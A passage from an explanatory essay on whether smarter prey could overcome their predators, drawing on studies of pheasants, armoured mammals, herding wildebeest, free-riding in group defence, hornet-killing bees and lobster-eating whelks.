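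Wooster and colleagues cite the guppy experiments and several studies of wild animals. African striped mice that did better in tests reacted faster to the silhouette of a predator and survived longer. Grey mouse lemurs with higher combined scores for problem-solving, spatial memory, self-control and understanding of cause and effect also survived better, in a place where predators cause most deaths. These are correlations, and health could partly explain them, since healthier animals may both do better in tests and live longer. Wooster and colleagues also mention the decline of large African carnivores as early human brains grew, though other researchers dispute the connection.

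If the hypothesis is right, prey that face several kinds of predator, such as one that ambushes and another that chases, should be more intelligent than prey that face only one. Populations on islands with few predators should also be less intelligent than their mainland relatives. Biologists could check this by giving the same learning tests to island and mainland animals, or to animals in fenced reserves with and without predators. They have yet to do most of this work. Wooster and colleagues also knew of no study that had tested whether more intelligent predators catch more prey.

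### Pheasants hunted by foxes

The closest evidence on the fox and the hen comes from pheasants. They belong to the same family as chickens, and foxes kill many of them. Researchers at the University of Exeter can raise pheasant chicks in identical conditions, test them, release them and track what happens to them.

In *Spatial memory predicts home range size and predation risk in pheasants* (2023), Heathcote, Whiteside and colleagues hatched 126 chicks and gave them three tests. The chicks had to learn which of two colours marked a food reward, remember which arms of a maze they had emptied a few minutes before, and remember a route through a more complicated maze for several hours. The researchers released the birds at ten weeks old with radio tags that recorded their positions up to eight times a minute.

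Foxes killed 45 of the pheasants during the study. They were less likely to kill birds that had learned the complicated maze faster. Skill at learning colours made no detectable difference, so the advantage came from one particular ability rather than from fast learning in general.

The benefit of a good memory for routes also depended on short-term memory. Birds that did well in both mazes survived best, birds that did badly in both survived fairly well, and birds that did well in only one survived worst. Heathcote and colleagues speculated that a bird with a good memory for routes but a poor short-term memory may range widely and meet more danger, then forget the hiding place it has just passed. If so, a slight increase in intelligence that improved only one kind of memory could make a bird that is poor at both more likely to die.

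The tracking data also suggest how memory protects a pheasant. Foxes tended to kill pheasants near the edges of the birds' ranges, where the birds had spent the least time. Other pheasants used the same spots and survived, but those spots were usually closer to the middle of their own ranges. Since the survivors also used dangerous places, their advantage probably came from knowing where to hide, which way to flee or when to be watchful.

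In an earlier experiment on the same farm, the less flexible birds lived longer. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, taught pheasant chicks where to find mealworms and then reversed the rule. One year the food moved from the far end of a board to the near end, and the next year from wells with a blue border to wells with a green one. Researchers often measure flexibility by how quickly an animal adjusts to such a change.

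Of the 154 birds, 76 were alive about two months after their release. The survivors had been roughly 30% slower than the others to adjust to the reversed rule. Birds that learned the original rule quickly survived better if they were heavy but worse if they were light. Heavier birds may be dominant over others and so better able to use a new source of food once they have learned about it.

Madden and colleagues looked for a benefit that could explain why slow adjusters lived longer. These birds had been no better at learning the original rule. They had explored less as chicks, which might have kept them away from danger, but how much a chick explored did not itself predict whether it survived. The researchers think inflexibility may have been useful in its own right. Feeders on the farm always contained grain, so a bird could learn where one was and keep going back. It would then meet fewer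 predators and get to know its surroundings well. The same habit could be disastrous where food supplies change from week to week.

The evidence for this effect is not strong. The effect was about the same size in both years, but only the first year's result was statistically significant by itself. That year, the team counted a bird as dead if it stopped appearing on camera, though they had good reason to think that few birds had left the area. The carcasses they recovered had been partly eaten, usually by mammals, probably foxes, and they could not always tell whether a predator had killed the bird or it had died of something else. Even so, the result is a useful warning about other studies. Madden and colleagues point out that scientists routinely call slow learners "poor" performers, which may discourage them from looking for cases where slow learners do better, or from publishing them.

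Both experiments are consistent with the idea that familiar ground protects a pheasant. A bird with an excellent memory can become familiar with a large area, but an inflexible bird can learn a small one by staying there, which takes less intelligence.

Early experience can also help pheasants survive, but that doesn't show that intelligence was responsible. In *Multiple behavioural, morphological and cognitive developmental changes arise from a single alteration* (2016), Whiteside, Sage and Madden gave some chicks raised perches during their first seven weeks. Fewer of these birds died after release than birds raised without perches. Their cognition had changed, but their bodies were also better suited to flying up to high branches and roosting there for long periods. They were also more likely to spend the night off the ground, where a fox would have more trouble reaching them.

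### Prey with little use for more intelligence

Wooster and colleagues accept that better cognition will not help every kind of prey. If an animal can escape by running or swimming faster than its predator, extra energy may be more useful in its muscles than in its brain. Camouflage can protect an animal before it has to make a decision. Some prey signal that they have seen the predator or are fit enough to outrun it, which can deter a chase. Armour and spines can also reduce the need for clever behaviour. In each case, a smarter animal might handle an attack slightly better and still leave fewer young, because its larger brain would save it too rarely to make up for the extra energy it used.

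## Compare it with cheaper defences

A prey animal can succeed without defeating its predators, as long as it breeds before one of them kills it. Intelligence is one of many traits that can help it do that. Besides speed, camouflage and spines, *A theory for investment across defences* lists avoiding places where predators are common, looking like something else, struggling when caught and being poisonous.

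An animal can also make up for its losses by having more young. If a hen hatches ten chicks and half of them survive to breed, she leaves five. She would leave six if 60% survived, or if she hatched twelve and half survived. Among mammals, larger brains tend to go with smaller litters. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that litter size was the only trait clearly linked to brain size in marsupials.

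### When a defence is worth its cost

Like extra intelligence, any other defence has to bring a net gain in fitness. *Multiple defense is an effective antipredator strategy in dinoflagellates*, a study of single-celled plankton, shows how to calculate that gain. When there are no predators, a defended individual is less fit than an undefended one by an amount C. When predators are present, an undefended individual loses an amount of fitness G, and a defended one loses K. The defence saves G − K, so it is worth having if this is greater than C.

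The same rule applies to each small addition to a defence. Natural selection favours more of the defence until the next addition would harm fitness as much as it helps. Beyond that point, animals with slightly less of it leave more young.

Suppose foxes kill 32 of every 100 ground-nesting birds before they can breed. Each unit of camouflage halves the number killed, and each unit of extra brain reduces it by a quarter. A unit of either costs the 100 birds as much lost breeding as four deaths would. These invented figures give the following savings if the birds develop only one of the two defences:

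| Unit added | Birds saved by camouflage | Birds saved by a larger brain | Cost of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 3.4 | 4 |

In birds with no other defence, selection would favour three units of extra brain. But two units of camouflage reduce the deaths from 32 to 8. An extra unit of brain would then save only two birds and lose four, so selection would act against it.

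People who expect slightly smarter prey to prosper often wrongly compare a smarter animal with an undefended one. They should compare it with an animal that has its usual defences, or with one that has put the same energy into a different defence.

A large brain can also shrink when another defence evolves. If the birds start with three units of extra brain and then evolve two units of camouflage, the third unit of brain saves only about one bird but still results in the loss of four, so birds with smaller brains leave more young.

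The example leaves out some advantages of intelligence. A larger brain may also help a bird find food and, unlike camouflage, may still be useful against a predator that hunts by smell. Some defences work better together. *The evolution of eyespots in skates and rays* gives the example of conspicuous warning signals combined with chemical or mechanical defences. Intelligence might complement camouflage in a similar way, if it helps a bird judge when to keep still and when to flee.

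### Armour and brain size in mammals

If defences replace one another in this way, well-armoured animals should have smaller brains. In *The correlated evolution of antipredator defences and brain size in mammals*, Stankowich and Romero (2017) tested this with 647 species from nearly every order of mammals. They compared each species' relative brain size with a score for its physical defences, such as armour, spines and noxious sprays. Related species often inherit both defences and brain size from a common ancestor, so several species of porcupine don't count as several independent cases. They therefore used the mammals' family tree to test whether the two traits had changed together.

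As lineages evolved stronger defences, their relative brain size fell. The only exceptions were mammals that live in trees, where finding a way through the branches probably takes more brainpower. Stankowich and Romero suggest two explanations. Armour and brain tissue both use a lot of energy, so an animal that puts more energy into one may have less for the other. An armoured animal may also have less need to watch for predators and judge how dangerous they are.

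The AFP report *Nature's tradeoffs* (2017) quotes the pair as concluding that defended species "become less intelligent". But their data are on brain size, and they did not test how well the animals learn or solve problems.

A correlation across species also can't show that armour caused the smaller brains. Diet could explain part of the pattern, because armoured mammals mostly eat insects, and *Energy Homeostasis in Monotremes* cites evidence that insect-eating mammals have smaller brains than carnivores and omnivores. Armoured mammals also tend to be of intermediate size and to live in simple, open habitats. Their size matters because researchers usually estimate expected brain size by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of brain and body mass. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that the true relationship is curved,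 so a species can seem to have an unusually large or small brain merely because of its body size.

Tenrecs, small mammals from Madagascar, show the same pattern within a single family. *Small but spiny* (Stankowich and Stensrud, 2019) found that as tenrecs evolved sturdier spines, their relative brain size fell. But spines were also more likely to evolve in tenrecs that had grown larger and moved into more open habitat, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of spines from those of body size and habitat either.

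Animals in open habitats don't always have smaller brains. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* reports that primates that spend more time on the ground, a rough measure of danger from predators, tended to have larger brains for their size. Greater danger may have favoured larger brains in primates, because they have no armour, and spines in tenrecs.

Comparing males and females of the same species avoids some of these problems, because the two sexes usually share a habitat and much of their diet. In *Brains vs Brawn*, Lopez, Tupas and Stankowich (2023) examined 413 skulls from 29 species of ruminants, which include deer, antelope and cattle. They measured the tusks, antlers or horns and filled each braincase with beads to find its volume. In species whose males had much larger weapons than the females, the males also tended to have smaller relative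 brains than the females. Chance alone would produce a link that strong about 1.4% of the time.

The other results are less clear. When Lopez and colleagues compared males across species, those with larger weapons did not have smaller brains, and the same was true of females. Among antlered species alone, they also found no link between sex differences in weapon size and sex differences in brain size. They argue that finding an effect in only 29 species suggests a strong relationship, but small samples can also exaggerate an effect. Male ruminants use these weapons mainly to fight each other, so the study tests the energy explanation but offers little evidence on whether an animal that is safer from predators needs less brain.

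### Defences can be costly or nearly free

Poison can have drawbacks for an animal beyond the energy needed to make it. Acquiring toxins can slow a young animal's growth, according to UKRI's *Optimal investment in costly anti-predator defences*, the summary of a British research project. The toxins make the animal more likely to survive each attack, but it takes longer to mature and may face more attacks before it can breed. *Defense against predators incurs high reproductive costs for the aposematic moth* reports that chemical defence also greatly reduces reproduction in the wood tiger moth.

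Ants seem to give up very little by having spines. Blanchard, Nakamura and colleagues (2020), in *Spine and dine*, collected colonies of spiny ants in southern China, where long-spined and short-spined species live side by side. They gave 89 colonies from 11 species access to sugar water across a bridge and recorded how soon the first ant arrived and how many workers followed. They also connected pairs of colonies to the same food to see which would dominate it, and tested the ants against a jumping spider that specialises in eating ants. Species with longer spines did at least as well as those with shorter spines on every measure.

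The ants had regular food before the trials, and each feeding trial lasted only an hour. The trials did not measure the energy needed to grow spines or test an older suggestion that long spines keep ants out of narrow nesting spaces. The team tested few colonies of several species, although it repeated the feeding and competition trials with 30 colonies each of two similar species. If spines really burden ants this little, a larger brain would have to save many more ants to be the better defence.

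### Safety in numbers without a plan

Joining a group can protect an animal even if the group never fights back. If a predator takes one animal at random from a group of N, each member's risk is 1/N. Biologists call this *dilution*. It works only if predators attack the group less than N times as often as they attack a lone animal. For example, if they attack a flock of ten three times as often as a lone bird, each member runs three tenths of the lone bird's risk.

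The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1971 that groups can form because each animal tries to put others between itself and danger, an idea known as the *selfish herd*. In a passage that Science 2.0 quotes, he imagined a snake hunting frogs that live around a circular lily pond. The snake may appear anywhere and eats the nearest frog. Each frog's *domain of danger* is therefore the stretch of bank closer to it than to any other frog.

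Suppose ten frogs sit a metre apart around a ten-metre bank, so that each has a 10% chance of being nearest to the snake. One frog jumps into the middle of a gap on the far side. The stretch of bank closest to it shrinks to half a metre, and its risk falls to 5%. The risk to each of its two new neighbours falls to 7.5%, while the risk to each of the two frogs beside the space it left rises to 15%. The snake still eats one frog. If every frog keeps moving towards the smallest gap, they end up crowded together, although none of them was trying to form a group or protect the others.

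*Selfish-herd behaviour of sheep under threat* (King, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) reports this kind of behaviour in real flocks. In computer simulations described in the University of Konstanz's *Why selfishness can lead to fairness*, individuals that sought only their own advantage also formed groups.

Group members also benefit from each other's watchfulness. Stanford University's *Flock Defense* considers a bird that spends half its time feeding and half watching for predators. If birds look up at random, the chance that at least one of N birds is watching is 1 − (1/2)^N. That is 75% for two birds and 99.9% for ten. A lone bird would have to stop feeding almost entirely to keep watch as well as ten birds do.

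Medium-sized flocks can be safer than larger ones. When experimenters sent a model hawk down a wire towards laughing doves, flocks of 4 to 15 birds reacted faster the larger they were. Flocks of more than 15 reacted more slowly, often because the birds were fighting over food. Falcons on a Californian estuary were also less successful against medium-sized flocks of shorebirds than against large flocks or single birds.

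Dilution gives slow animals less protection if the predator can pick them out. *Gregarious Behaviour of Evasive Prey* (Eshel, Sansone and Shaked, 2005) models a predator that is more likely to chase the herd members that are easiest to catch. Suppose a herd has three animals that the predator would catch 10%, 20% and 30% of the time if it chased them. If it chooses in proportion to how easy they are to catch, it chases the slowest half the time, compared with a third of the time if it chooses at random.

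The slowest animal may still be better off in the herd, because leaving would mark it as an easy target. Once the faster animals have grouped together, any animal on its own is probably slow, so the predator does better to chase loners.

### Lions and wildebeest in the Serengeti

Herds can also make prey harder to find. *Group formation stabilizes predator–prey dynamics* (Fryxell, Mosser and colleagues, 2007) models lions hunting wildebeest in the Serengeti, a savannah region of East Africa. A lion looking for prey walks about 10 km a day and can attack animals within 200 metres on either side, so it covers about 4 km² a day. Since 29% of attacks on wildebeest succeed, this is equivalent to catching every wildebeest in 1.16 km², ignoring the time the lion needs to kill and digest them.

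At a density of about 50 wildebeest per km², a solitary lion hunting scattered wildebeest would kill 0.674 a day, or about two every three days. When the wildebeest gather in herds, most of the land is empty, so a lion meets them much less often. With both species in groups, the modelled kill rate fell by 90%, to 0.064 per lion per day, or about one every 16 days.

Only part of the reduction comes from the wildebeest's behaviour. If the wildebeest form herds but the lions hunt alone, the team's equations give about 0.27 kills per lion per day, a reduction of 60%. The rest comes from the lions' own grouping, because lions that walk together search roughly the same ground as a single lion and then share what they catch. Lions live in prides for other reasons, such as defending their cubs and territory.

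The 2007 model used an average pride of 6.3 adults, so it probably understates how efficiently lions hunt. *Fission-Fusion Group Dynamics and Cooperative Hunting Stabilise Social Carnivore Populations* (Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues, 2025) found that prides typically split into small groups to hunt. For lions hunting in pairs, the 2007 equations give a reduction of about 75% instead of 90%.

The model also assumes that a herd is no easier to notice than a single wildebeest. Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing effects of group formation by Serengeti herbivores on predator-prey dynamics*, lacked the data to check this. They calculated that herding would bring no benefit if each extra animal let lions detect the herd from 200 metres further away. But lions would then have to notice 100 gazelles from 20 km, which the team considered inconceivable. The true benefit of herding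 may therefore be smaller than the model predicts, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Seasonal migration also protects wildebeest by taking them out of a pride's reach for much of the year. In the 2007 model, lions killed 82% fewer wildebeest when herds were scarce than when they were plentiful. Herding and migration together reduced predation nearly a hundredfold. Earlier research cited by the team suggests that more Serengeti wildebeest die of starvation than from predators. A larger brain would need more food, so it could raise a wildebeest's risk of starving while protecting it from a danger that herding and migration already reduce.

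## Ask whether prey would fight together

Herding and migration protect wildebeest without any animal taking a risk for the others. But when some animals drive a predator away, only they risk their lives, while the whole herd benefits, including the animals that didn't help. Whether cattle evolve to attack wolves therefore depends on what each attacker gains. People who imagine cattle trampling a wolf pack usually consider the gain to the whole herd instead.

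### A herd of 200 and its lions

Suppose lions kill 10 animals a year from a herd of 200. Twenty animals attacking together could drive the lions off for three months, and each attacker would run a 2% risk of dying in the fight. The lions would otherwise have killed 2.5 animals in those three months. On average, 0.4 attackers (20 × 0.02) would die, so the attack would save about two lives overall.

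A single attacker, however, risks more than she gains. If she contributes a twentieth of the success, she saves 2.5 ÷ 20 = 0.125 lives, spread over 200 animals. This lowers her own risk of death by 0.125 ÷ 200, or about 0.06 percentage points, while attacking adds 2 percentage points. A cow that hangs back gets almost the same protection without the added risk. She leaves more calves, they inherit her caution, and eventually hardly any animal in the herd will attack. Yet every animal would be better off if the herd chose its attackers by lot. Each would then have a one in ten chance of having to fight, which would add 0.2 percentage points to its risk of death, while the lions' absence would subtract 1.25.

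*Free-riding* means sharing in what a group achieves without sharing the effort or risk. A group whose members are tempted to free-ride has a *collective action problem*. *Intergroup encounters in Verreaux's sifakas (Propithecus verreauxi)*, a study of lemurs, notes that such problems seem to be less common in primates that live in small groups or help raise each other's young.

The argument that cattle could trample their predators depends on treating a species as one agent with one set of interests. But each animal in a herd of 200 has its own interests, and a species is even less united. If one herd killed the lions, neighbouring herds would benefit without taking any risk, and their calves would compete with the attackers' calves for grass.

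### How closely related the herd would have to be

An animal can also pass on its genes by saving relatives, who carry many of the same ones. W. D. Hamilton, who described the selfish herd, had earlier worked out when this makes a sacrifice worthwhile. According to *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours helping if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the others gain and *r* is their *relatedness*, the probability that two animals share a given gene by recent descent. In the herd, an attacker saves the other 199 animals about 0.124 lives between them. Her own loss is the 2% risk minus the 0.06% she gets back, or about 0.0194 lives. Attacking therefore pays if *r* is greater than 0.0194 ÷ 0.124, which is about 0.16. First cousins have a relatedness of 0.125 and half-siblings 0.25, so the average pair in the herd would have to be more closely related than cousins.

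Large groups of mammals can be much less closely related than that. Spotted hyenas live in clans of up to 130, with an average relatedness of only about 0.01, according to Montgomery, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of hyena participation in risky collective action*. If the herd were as distantly related as a hyena clan, the twenty attackers would have to save about 27 lives in three months to make their risk worthwhile, but the lions kill only ten animals a year.

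A mother defending her own calf faces a much easier test. Her relatedness to it is 0.5, so a 2% risk is worth taking if it raises the calf's chance of survival by more than 4 percentage points.

### When every animal would attack if the others did

Sometimes no animal wants to free-ride and the attack still doesn't happen. Suppose a herd of only 20 loses one animal a year to lions. An attack by all 20 would keep the lions away for a year, but it fails if even one animal stays behind. Each animal would face a 2% risk of dying in the fight and avoid a 5% risk of being killed by the lions that year. An animal that stays behind gains nothing, because the lions then stay too.

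This is a *coordination problem*. Each animal would attack if it were sure that the others would, but a little doubt would stop it. If each of the other 19 is 95% likely to charge, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^19, or about 38%. The expected benefit falls from 5 points to 1.9, slightly less than the risk. A herd could stay passive forever even though every member would prefer a joint attack.

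Coordination is not the only obstacle to prey fighting together, though people who think that chickens need only notice their advantage assume it is. A cleverer herd might well coordinate by an agreed signal. In the herd of 200, a signal would not help, because an animal certain that the other 19 would attack would still do better to stay behind. Even if the attack were sure to fail without her, she would be taking a 2% risk to reduce her own risk by 1.25%.

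### What intelligence changes

A cleverer animal could remember which companions had hung back and punish them. To make attacking worthwhile in the herd of 200, the punishment would have to be about as bad as a 1.9% risk of death. But punishing a large animal is also risky, and the whole herd benefits when shirkers start fighting, so each animal would do best to leave the punishing to others.

Refusing to help a cheat next time is safer and works well between two animals, but it works badly in a herd, because an animal that refuses to attack leaves the cheat and every other member exposed to the lions. The intelligence that helps an animal keep track of cheats may also help it see when it can get away with cheating.

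In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), McNally, Brown and Jackson simulated both effects. Populations of 50 simple artificial neural networks played repeated games against each other, choosing in each round whether to cooperate. A network could have up to ten units for calculation and ten for memory, and the researchers measured intelligence by the number of units. Networks that scored more points had more offspring, but each extra unit carried a penalty. Random mutations added or removed units. The team ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time.

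One game was the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which a player always scores more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The other was the *snowdrift game*. *Evolution of Cooperation* explains it with two drivers stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift: each would like the other to do the digging, but a driver may prefer digging alone to staying stuck. McNally and colleagues used these scores:

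| | Both cooperate | Neither cooperates | Only one cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 each | 2 each | 1 for the cooperator, 7 for the other |
| Snowdrift game | 5 each | 1 each | 2 for the cooperator, 8 for the other |

Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was starting to spread. Networks with some memory could then cooperate with partners that cooperated and refuse those that didn't. Once cooperation was common, networks that always cooperated did just as well without memory and avoided its fitness penalty, so they multiplied. That gave cheating an advantage again, and cooperation collapsed. Some networks evolved to cooperate at first and then cheat. Others kept cooperating after a few betrayals, then never cooperated with that partner again.

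More intelligent populations cooperated slightly less on average in the prisoner's dilemma and very slightly more in the snowdrift game. In both games intelligence made extremes more common, so the more intelligent populations had both the most cooperative periods and some very uncooperative ones. Greater intelligence did not reliably increase cooperation even though the networks met in pairs, where a player can punish a cheat without harming anyone else. Cooperation would probably be harder in a herd than in these simulations.

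### Deserters among monkeys and laggards among lions

Larger groups of white-faced capuchin monkeys in Panama often lose territorial fights to smaller ones. *Larger monkey groups lose fights because they contain more deserters* (Yong, 2011) describes how Margaret Crofoot and Ian Gilby used radio collars to follow six groups. Each extra member raised a group's odds of winning by 10%, but every 100 metres from the centre of its territory lowered them by 31%. Fighting 100 metres farther from the centre therefore cancelled out the advantage of about four extra monkeys.

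To find out why, the researchers hid loudspeakers in the forest and played the calls of rival groups. *Cheating monkeys undermine group strength in enemy territory* reports that free-riding weakens large groups. The odds that a capuchin would run away rose by 25% for each extra member of its group. If that rate held over a wide range, a monkey with a 10% chance of fleeing would have a roughly even chance in a group with ten more members. Monkeys near the border of their territory also fled nearly twice as often as those in the middle. The experiment doesn't show whether capuchins work out how little their own effort matters or simply tend to be bolder in small groups.

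Other primates show a similar pattern. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* cites comparisons in which species with larger groups shared more of their range with neighbours, perhaps because large groups are worse at keeping others out. Free-riding also depends on what is at stake. Arseneau-Robar, Teichroeb and colleagues (2024) found that female colobus monkeys free-rode less when population growth increased competition between groups.

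Female lions can tell which of their companions are unreliable. In *Modes of Cooperation During Territorial Defense by African Lions*, Grinnell (2002) describes an experiment by Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer, who played the roars of unfamiliar females to eight prides over two years. Some lionesses consistently led the approach to the loudspeaker, while others lagged behind. The researchers then compared how six leaders behaved with another leader and with a laggard. These are the averages:

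| | With another leader | With a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover the first 100 metres | 110 seconds | 192 seconds |
| Gap between the two lionesses | 10 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Glances back at the companion | 1 | 4.3 |

The leaders were warier when a laggard was with them, but they did not punish her by refusing to go. Of the 12 laggards, three lagged least when the pride most needed them, three lagged most at those times, and six behaved the same whatever the odds. Laggards were no smaller than leaders, and nobody has found anything else they do for the leaders in return.

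Grinnell's explanation is that a lioness gains more from keeping the territory than she loses by tolerating a free-rider, who is usually a close relative. Male lions have even more to lose. They typically hold a pride for only two or three years, and a lone male rarely gets one at all. Only one of 29 lone males succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 groups of four or more. When males heard a similar number of strangers, they approached the loudspeaker in all 28 trials, whether or not their companions were relatives. Lions seem to have the memory needed to reward helpers and punish cheats, but they cooperate mainly because each of them benefits directly.

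### Animals that attack a stronger enemy

Capuchins and lions faced rivals of their own species, but spotted hyenas gang up on lions, which compete with them for food and weigh 2.4 times as much. In the Kenyan population that Montgomery and colleagues studied, lions caused at least 27% of the hyena deaths with a known cause.

In *Lions, hyenas and mobs (Oh my!)*, Lehmann, Montgomery and colleagues analysed 27 years of encounters between lions and hyenas in Kenya. Hyenas mobbed the lions in 157 of the 761 encounters where at least two hyenas were present, or about 21%. Half of the mobs had four hyenas or fewer, although a typical close encounter involved 14, so most hyenas probably stayed out of any given attack. Mobbing was more likely when more hyenas were present. At carcasses, hyenas mobbed lions in 32% of encounters without male lions and 21% of those with them.

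Hyenas were more likely to get food from the lions when they mobbed more often. Montgomery and colleagues found that hyenas that took part were more likely to eat afterwards than those that didn't, which gives each animal a reason to join. Hyenas joined more readily when close relatives or familiar companions were taking part, or when they had just exchanged greetings, which may help with coordination. But a successful mob gets food without killing the lions. When researchers tracked both species with GPS collars, hyenas mostly moved away from lions, while male lions moved towards hyenas, according to Nautilus' *The Hidden Power Struggle Between Lions and Hyenas*.

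Pied flycatchers, which are small songbirds, may help neighbours that have helped them. *Game theory in biology*, a review by Leimar and McNamara (2023), cites field experiments in which neighbouring pairs appeared to return each other's help in mobbing predators. They also give reasons for doubt. Parents with a nest nearby often start a mob, and birds that join later run less risk and may benefit directly if the predator leaves. Many of those birds belong to other species, and keeping track of favours between them would take surprisingly sophisticated thinking. Leimar and McNamara consider the question unsettled and cite another review, which concluded that firm evidence of animals trading favours is rare. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* reports a case among unrelated superb starlings, but they were helping to raise young, which is much less dangerous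 than fighting a predator.

Large grazing animals defend themselves together more often. *Social Behaviour of Horses in Response to Vocalisations of Predators* cites reports of defensive circles and protection of the young in animals including musk oxen, bison and cattle. An animal that leaves a circle exposes its flanks, so staying is probably in its own interest. *The King in the Crosshairs* describes a video in which wolves went after a European bison calf but gave up when the adults charged. In another video, from 2017, bison chased away four wolves. The wolves survived both times and could come back.

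Buffalo herds also seem to protect their members from lions, but only partly. *The Winner Takes it All* reports that 81% of the buffalo killed by lions at Lake Manyara in Tanzania were adult males, which often leave the herd. We can't tell how much safer the herd was without knowing what share of all the buffalo were adult males. Buffalo still made up 62% of the lions' diet.

Where a predator threatens only the young, the rest of the herd may do nothing. In Discover Wildlife, a safari guide describes watching baboons kill a Thomson's gazelle fawn in Kenya. The mother chased them up two trees, but whenever she ran at one group, the other climbed down and took some of the meat. None of the other gazelles helped her. Baboons don't threaten adult gazelles, so the others would have been taking a risk only for a fawn that wasn't theirs.

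### Bees that cook hornets

Unlike the imaginary cattle, Japanese honeybees fight together. Giant hornets raid their nests in autumn to steal larvae and pupae. When a hornet tries to enter, more than 500 workers surround it in a tight ball and vibrate their flight muscles, as *Detection of Neural Activity in the Brains of Japanese Honeybee Workers* describes. The temperature inside rises to almost 47°C, which kills the hornet within about 30 to 60 minutes but does not kill the bees. *Hornets and Honey Bees*, a review, adds that the ball cuts off oxygen and fills with carbon dioxide. The bees use fewer workers against smaller species of hornet, sometimes under 100.

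Honeybees are *eusocial*, which means most members of a colony don't breed but help raise the young of the few that do. A worker that dies in the ball therefore loses few or no offspring, so *c* in Hamilton's rule is small. If the hornets destroy the colony, she loses the relatives through whom she passes on her genes.

Workers are also closely related. Full sister bees have a relatedness of 0.75 instead of the usual 0.5, because a male bee has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Half-sisters have a relatedness of 0.25. A queen mates with many males, and if ten father equal shares of the workers, average relatedness is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3. That is nearly twice the relatedness the herd of 200 would need, even though a cow has far more to lose by dying.

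This helps explain why small birds don't swarm an attacker as bees do, even though birds are much smarter than bees. Birds that flock together mostly have their own young to raise. McNally and colleagues suggest that high relatedness may even hold back the evolution of intelligence, because animals that gain by cooperating unconditionally don't need to keep track of who cheats. A bee colony acts almost as a single agent, but a bee species doesn't, because its colonies compete with each other.

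European honeybees are eusocial too, and giant hornets often destroy their colonies in Japan. Beekeepers brought the bees there in the nineteenth century, and the bees' stings don't work against the hornet's hard outer shell, according to *Identification of kakusei, a Nuclear Non-Coding RNA, as an Immediate Early Gene*. They had never lived alongside giant hornets, so they had not evolved a defence. *Lethality of Honey Bee Stings to Heavily Armored Hornets* notes that balling typically works where bees and hornets have evolved together. Italian honeybees, a European variety, form balls around *Vespa velutina*, an Asian hornet unfamiliar to them, but ineffectively. The Japanese bees' defence evolved over a long history with the giant hornet, so no bee had to work it out for itself.

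### Whelks that ate their predators

Off the west coast of South Africa, rock lobsters eat whelks at Malgas Island, but whelks eat rock lobsters at Marcus Island, only 4 km away. At Malgas, lobsters made up about 70% of the total weight of life on the seabed. In *Predator-Prey Role Reversal in a Marine Benthic Ecosystem*, Barkai and McQuaid (1988) investigated why Marcus had almost no lobsters, although it had plenty for them to eat.

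The researchers first kept eight lobsters in cages at Marcus Island. All of them survived for more than nine months, so lobsters could live in the water there. The team then tagged 1,000 lobsters from Malgas, built shelters for them at Marcus and let them go. Whelks, which are sea snails, attacked hundreds of them straight away, and a week later the researchers found no live lobsters.

Since tagging might have injured the lobsters and attracted the whelks, the team repeated the release five times with smaller groups of untagged animals. The lobsters could escape for a while by swimming, but more whelks climbed on each time they touched the bottom, until the lobsters were too heavy to get away. On average, more than 300 whelks killed each lobster within 15 minutes and stripped its flesh in less than an hour.

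Marcus Island had about 277 whelks of the attacking kinds per square metre, so a lobster that landed there had almost enough whelks within a metre or so to kill it. Malgas had 14 per square metre, so the same number would have had to come from more than 20 square metres. The whelks had no free-riding problem, because each one that joined in got a meal. They also didn't need a plan, since each could crawl towards food.

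The whelks probably did not drive out the original lobsters. Local fishermen told the researchers that both islands had similar numbers of lobsters until about 20 years earlier. A period of low oxygen in the early 1970s may have killed the lobsters at Marcus or driven them away, after which the whelks multiplied and kept new lobsters from settling. *When Snails Attack* (2018) reports that surveys in 2016 still found many lobsters at Malgas and none at Marcus. A difference in intelligence between the two animals can't explain why predator and prey are reversed from one island to the other.

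Even at Malgas, one of the attacking whelk species survives among the lobsters, because a crust of tiny animals called bryozoans grows on its shell and seems to make it taste bad. When Barkai and McQuaid offered captive lobsters equal numbers of crusted whelks, whelks of the same species with the crust scraped off, and whelks of another species, only 6% of the 242 whelks the lobsters ate were crusted.

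If the 3,000 hens in Brittany did kill their fox, they may have had a similar advantage, because there were so many of them and the fox was shut in.

Prey can eat their predators without outnumbering them in a fight. *Early life-history predator-prey reversal in two cyprinid fishes* explains that prey fish can eat the eggs and larvae of the fish that hunt them, and that some may eat more predators in a lifetime than an adult predator eats prey. In *An Unprecedented Role Reversal*, beetle larvae lure frogs and other amphibians, then attach to them and eat them. One toad swallowed a larva and regurgitated it unharmed about two hours later, and the larva then ate the toad.

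## Let the predator respond

Foxes would respond to slightly smarter chickens, though people who imagine such chickens usually assume the fox stays the same. A fox that kept missing hens would hunt differently or look for other food. If it still went hungry, it would raise fewer cubs, so the number of foxes would change. The foxes that could still catch alert hens would leave the most descendants, so over many generations foxes would get better at catching them.

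### Arms races

Predators and prey can enter an *arms race*, in which each side's improvement selects for a counter-improvement in the other. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs suggested the *life–dinner principle* as one reason a side might have an advantage. A rabbit runs for its life, while a fox runs only for its dinner. A slow rabbit dies, but a slow fox may raise some cubs before it starves. Selection should therefore be stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should stay ahead. If so, prey have an advantage that doesn't depend on being smarter than their predators.

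*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) tested this reasoning with mathematical models and compared it with the *rare-enemy principle*, which Dawkins proposed in 1982. Prey usually far outnumber their predators, so a rabbit may seldom meet a fox, but a fox has to catch prey all its life.

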